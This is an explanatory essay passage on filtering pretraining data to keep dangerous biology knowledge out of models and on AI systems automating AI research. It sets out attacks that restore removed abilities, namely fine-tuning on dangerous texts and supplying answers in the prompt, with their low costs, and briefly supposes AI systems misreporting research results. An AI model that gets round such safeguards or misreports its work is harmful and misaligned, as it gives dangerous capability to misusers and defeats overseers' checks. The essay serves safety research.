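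1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining data, stay in.
2. A small language model, fine-tuned on examples labelled by experts, reads the rest and removes those it classifies as dangerous.

Running the filter took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The team also tried a stricter version that removed every document the blocklist caught.

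Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the training data. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but less harmful biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not harm the models' general abilities.

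The table compares filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology texts | resists for up to 10,000 steps | fails far sooner |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | no effect | soon fails |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | fails | resists |
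| Fine-tuning, then putting the answer in the prompt | fails | fails |

The two methods protect against different attacks, and combining them generally worked best, but the combination also failed against the last attack. A filtered model that can search the web may find the information it never learned.

The attack with 10,000 steps used 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the number used in the original training run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps would add little cost, and suggest that getting the texts would be harder. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

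Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained on protein sequences instead of words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing viral proteins reduced performance on them more in larger models. One test measured the correlation between laboratory results and the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

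However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost abilities. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 and took an amount of computation usually estimated at 0.2 to 0.4% of that used in pretraining. Smaller models cost less to restore.

Filtering can also be more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine and kept the rest of each document. They chose medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 as much compute. With whole documents removed instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, as it did for proteins.

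Some researchers worry that a model must know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse requests about it. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical tokens filtered out learned to refuse medical requests better than an ordinary model did. Others found, however, that removing toxic text from pretraining can make models less robust to some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from many sources.

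Results from image generators are similar. According to *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model pretrained without any unsafe pictures still produced them 16.6% of the time. Fine-tuning it on only safe pictures raised the rate to 25.3%, perhaps because an image generator can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture.

Developers can both filter the pretraining data and train the model for safety afterwards. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the makers of the language model Beam removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data before pretraining, then trained the model on safety principles. They plan to add filters for specific harms later.

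Filtering training data is a good answer to the claim that the only practical fixes are those made after training. It gives weaker support to a science of training, because it needed no theory of how networks learn. O'Brien and colleagues reasoned only that a model would struggle to reveal facts it had never seen.

### AI will do the research

If AI systems can run the experiments and find better ways to train models, people may not need a theory. AI companies' own reports suggest that this is no longer far off. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI describes how it uses AI in its own research and says it has built an "automated research intern". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take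 a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday, though people still decide what needs doing. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a similar change. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. By September, Claude's share was above 90%, according to the company's filing to go public. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude did so 51% of the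 time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

More code does not mean proportionally more research. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). None of these figures measures whether anyone understands training better.

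Simon and colleagues expect people working with AI to make the important discoveries for some time. Reports so far fit that expectation, but Claude's progress at choosing next steps is a reason to doubt that this will last. Simon and colleagues also argue that to oversee AI systems, people need a theory they can understand. Biderman and colleagues warn that automated research could produce better models without any understanding.

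Suppose an AI system discovers a mixture of training data that stops models from reciting private text. Developers train 100 models on it with different seeds, and none recites any, but nobody can say why the mixture works. The developers have met a demanding standard of control, since they chose a property in advance and reliably obtained it. But even with no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. They also don't know whether the mixture would work for a larger model or another language. Without a good explanation, they don't know where to expect trouble and must test every change.

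The AI system might instead have an explanation that is too long for any person to follow. Researchers could test it by asking for surprising predictions about new kinds of training run, much as Darwin predicted the existence of a moth from an orchid. If the predictions kept coming true, the explanation would meet several of Kuhn's standards for a good theory, none of which requires that a person be able to follow it. It would then be reasonable to say that the AI system understood training, while the people using it had only control and good grounds for trusting the system.

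Trusting AI systems to both do and check this research would be hardest to justify where safety is at stake. People might not notice a mistake that all the systems shared, or a result that one of them had misreported. Faster research also does not guarantee control. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its September report that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, with AI that remains aligned with human intentions.
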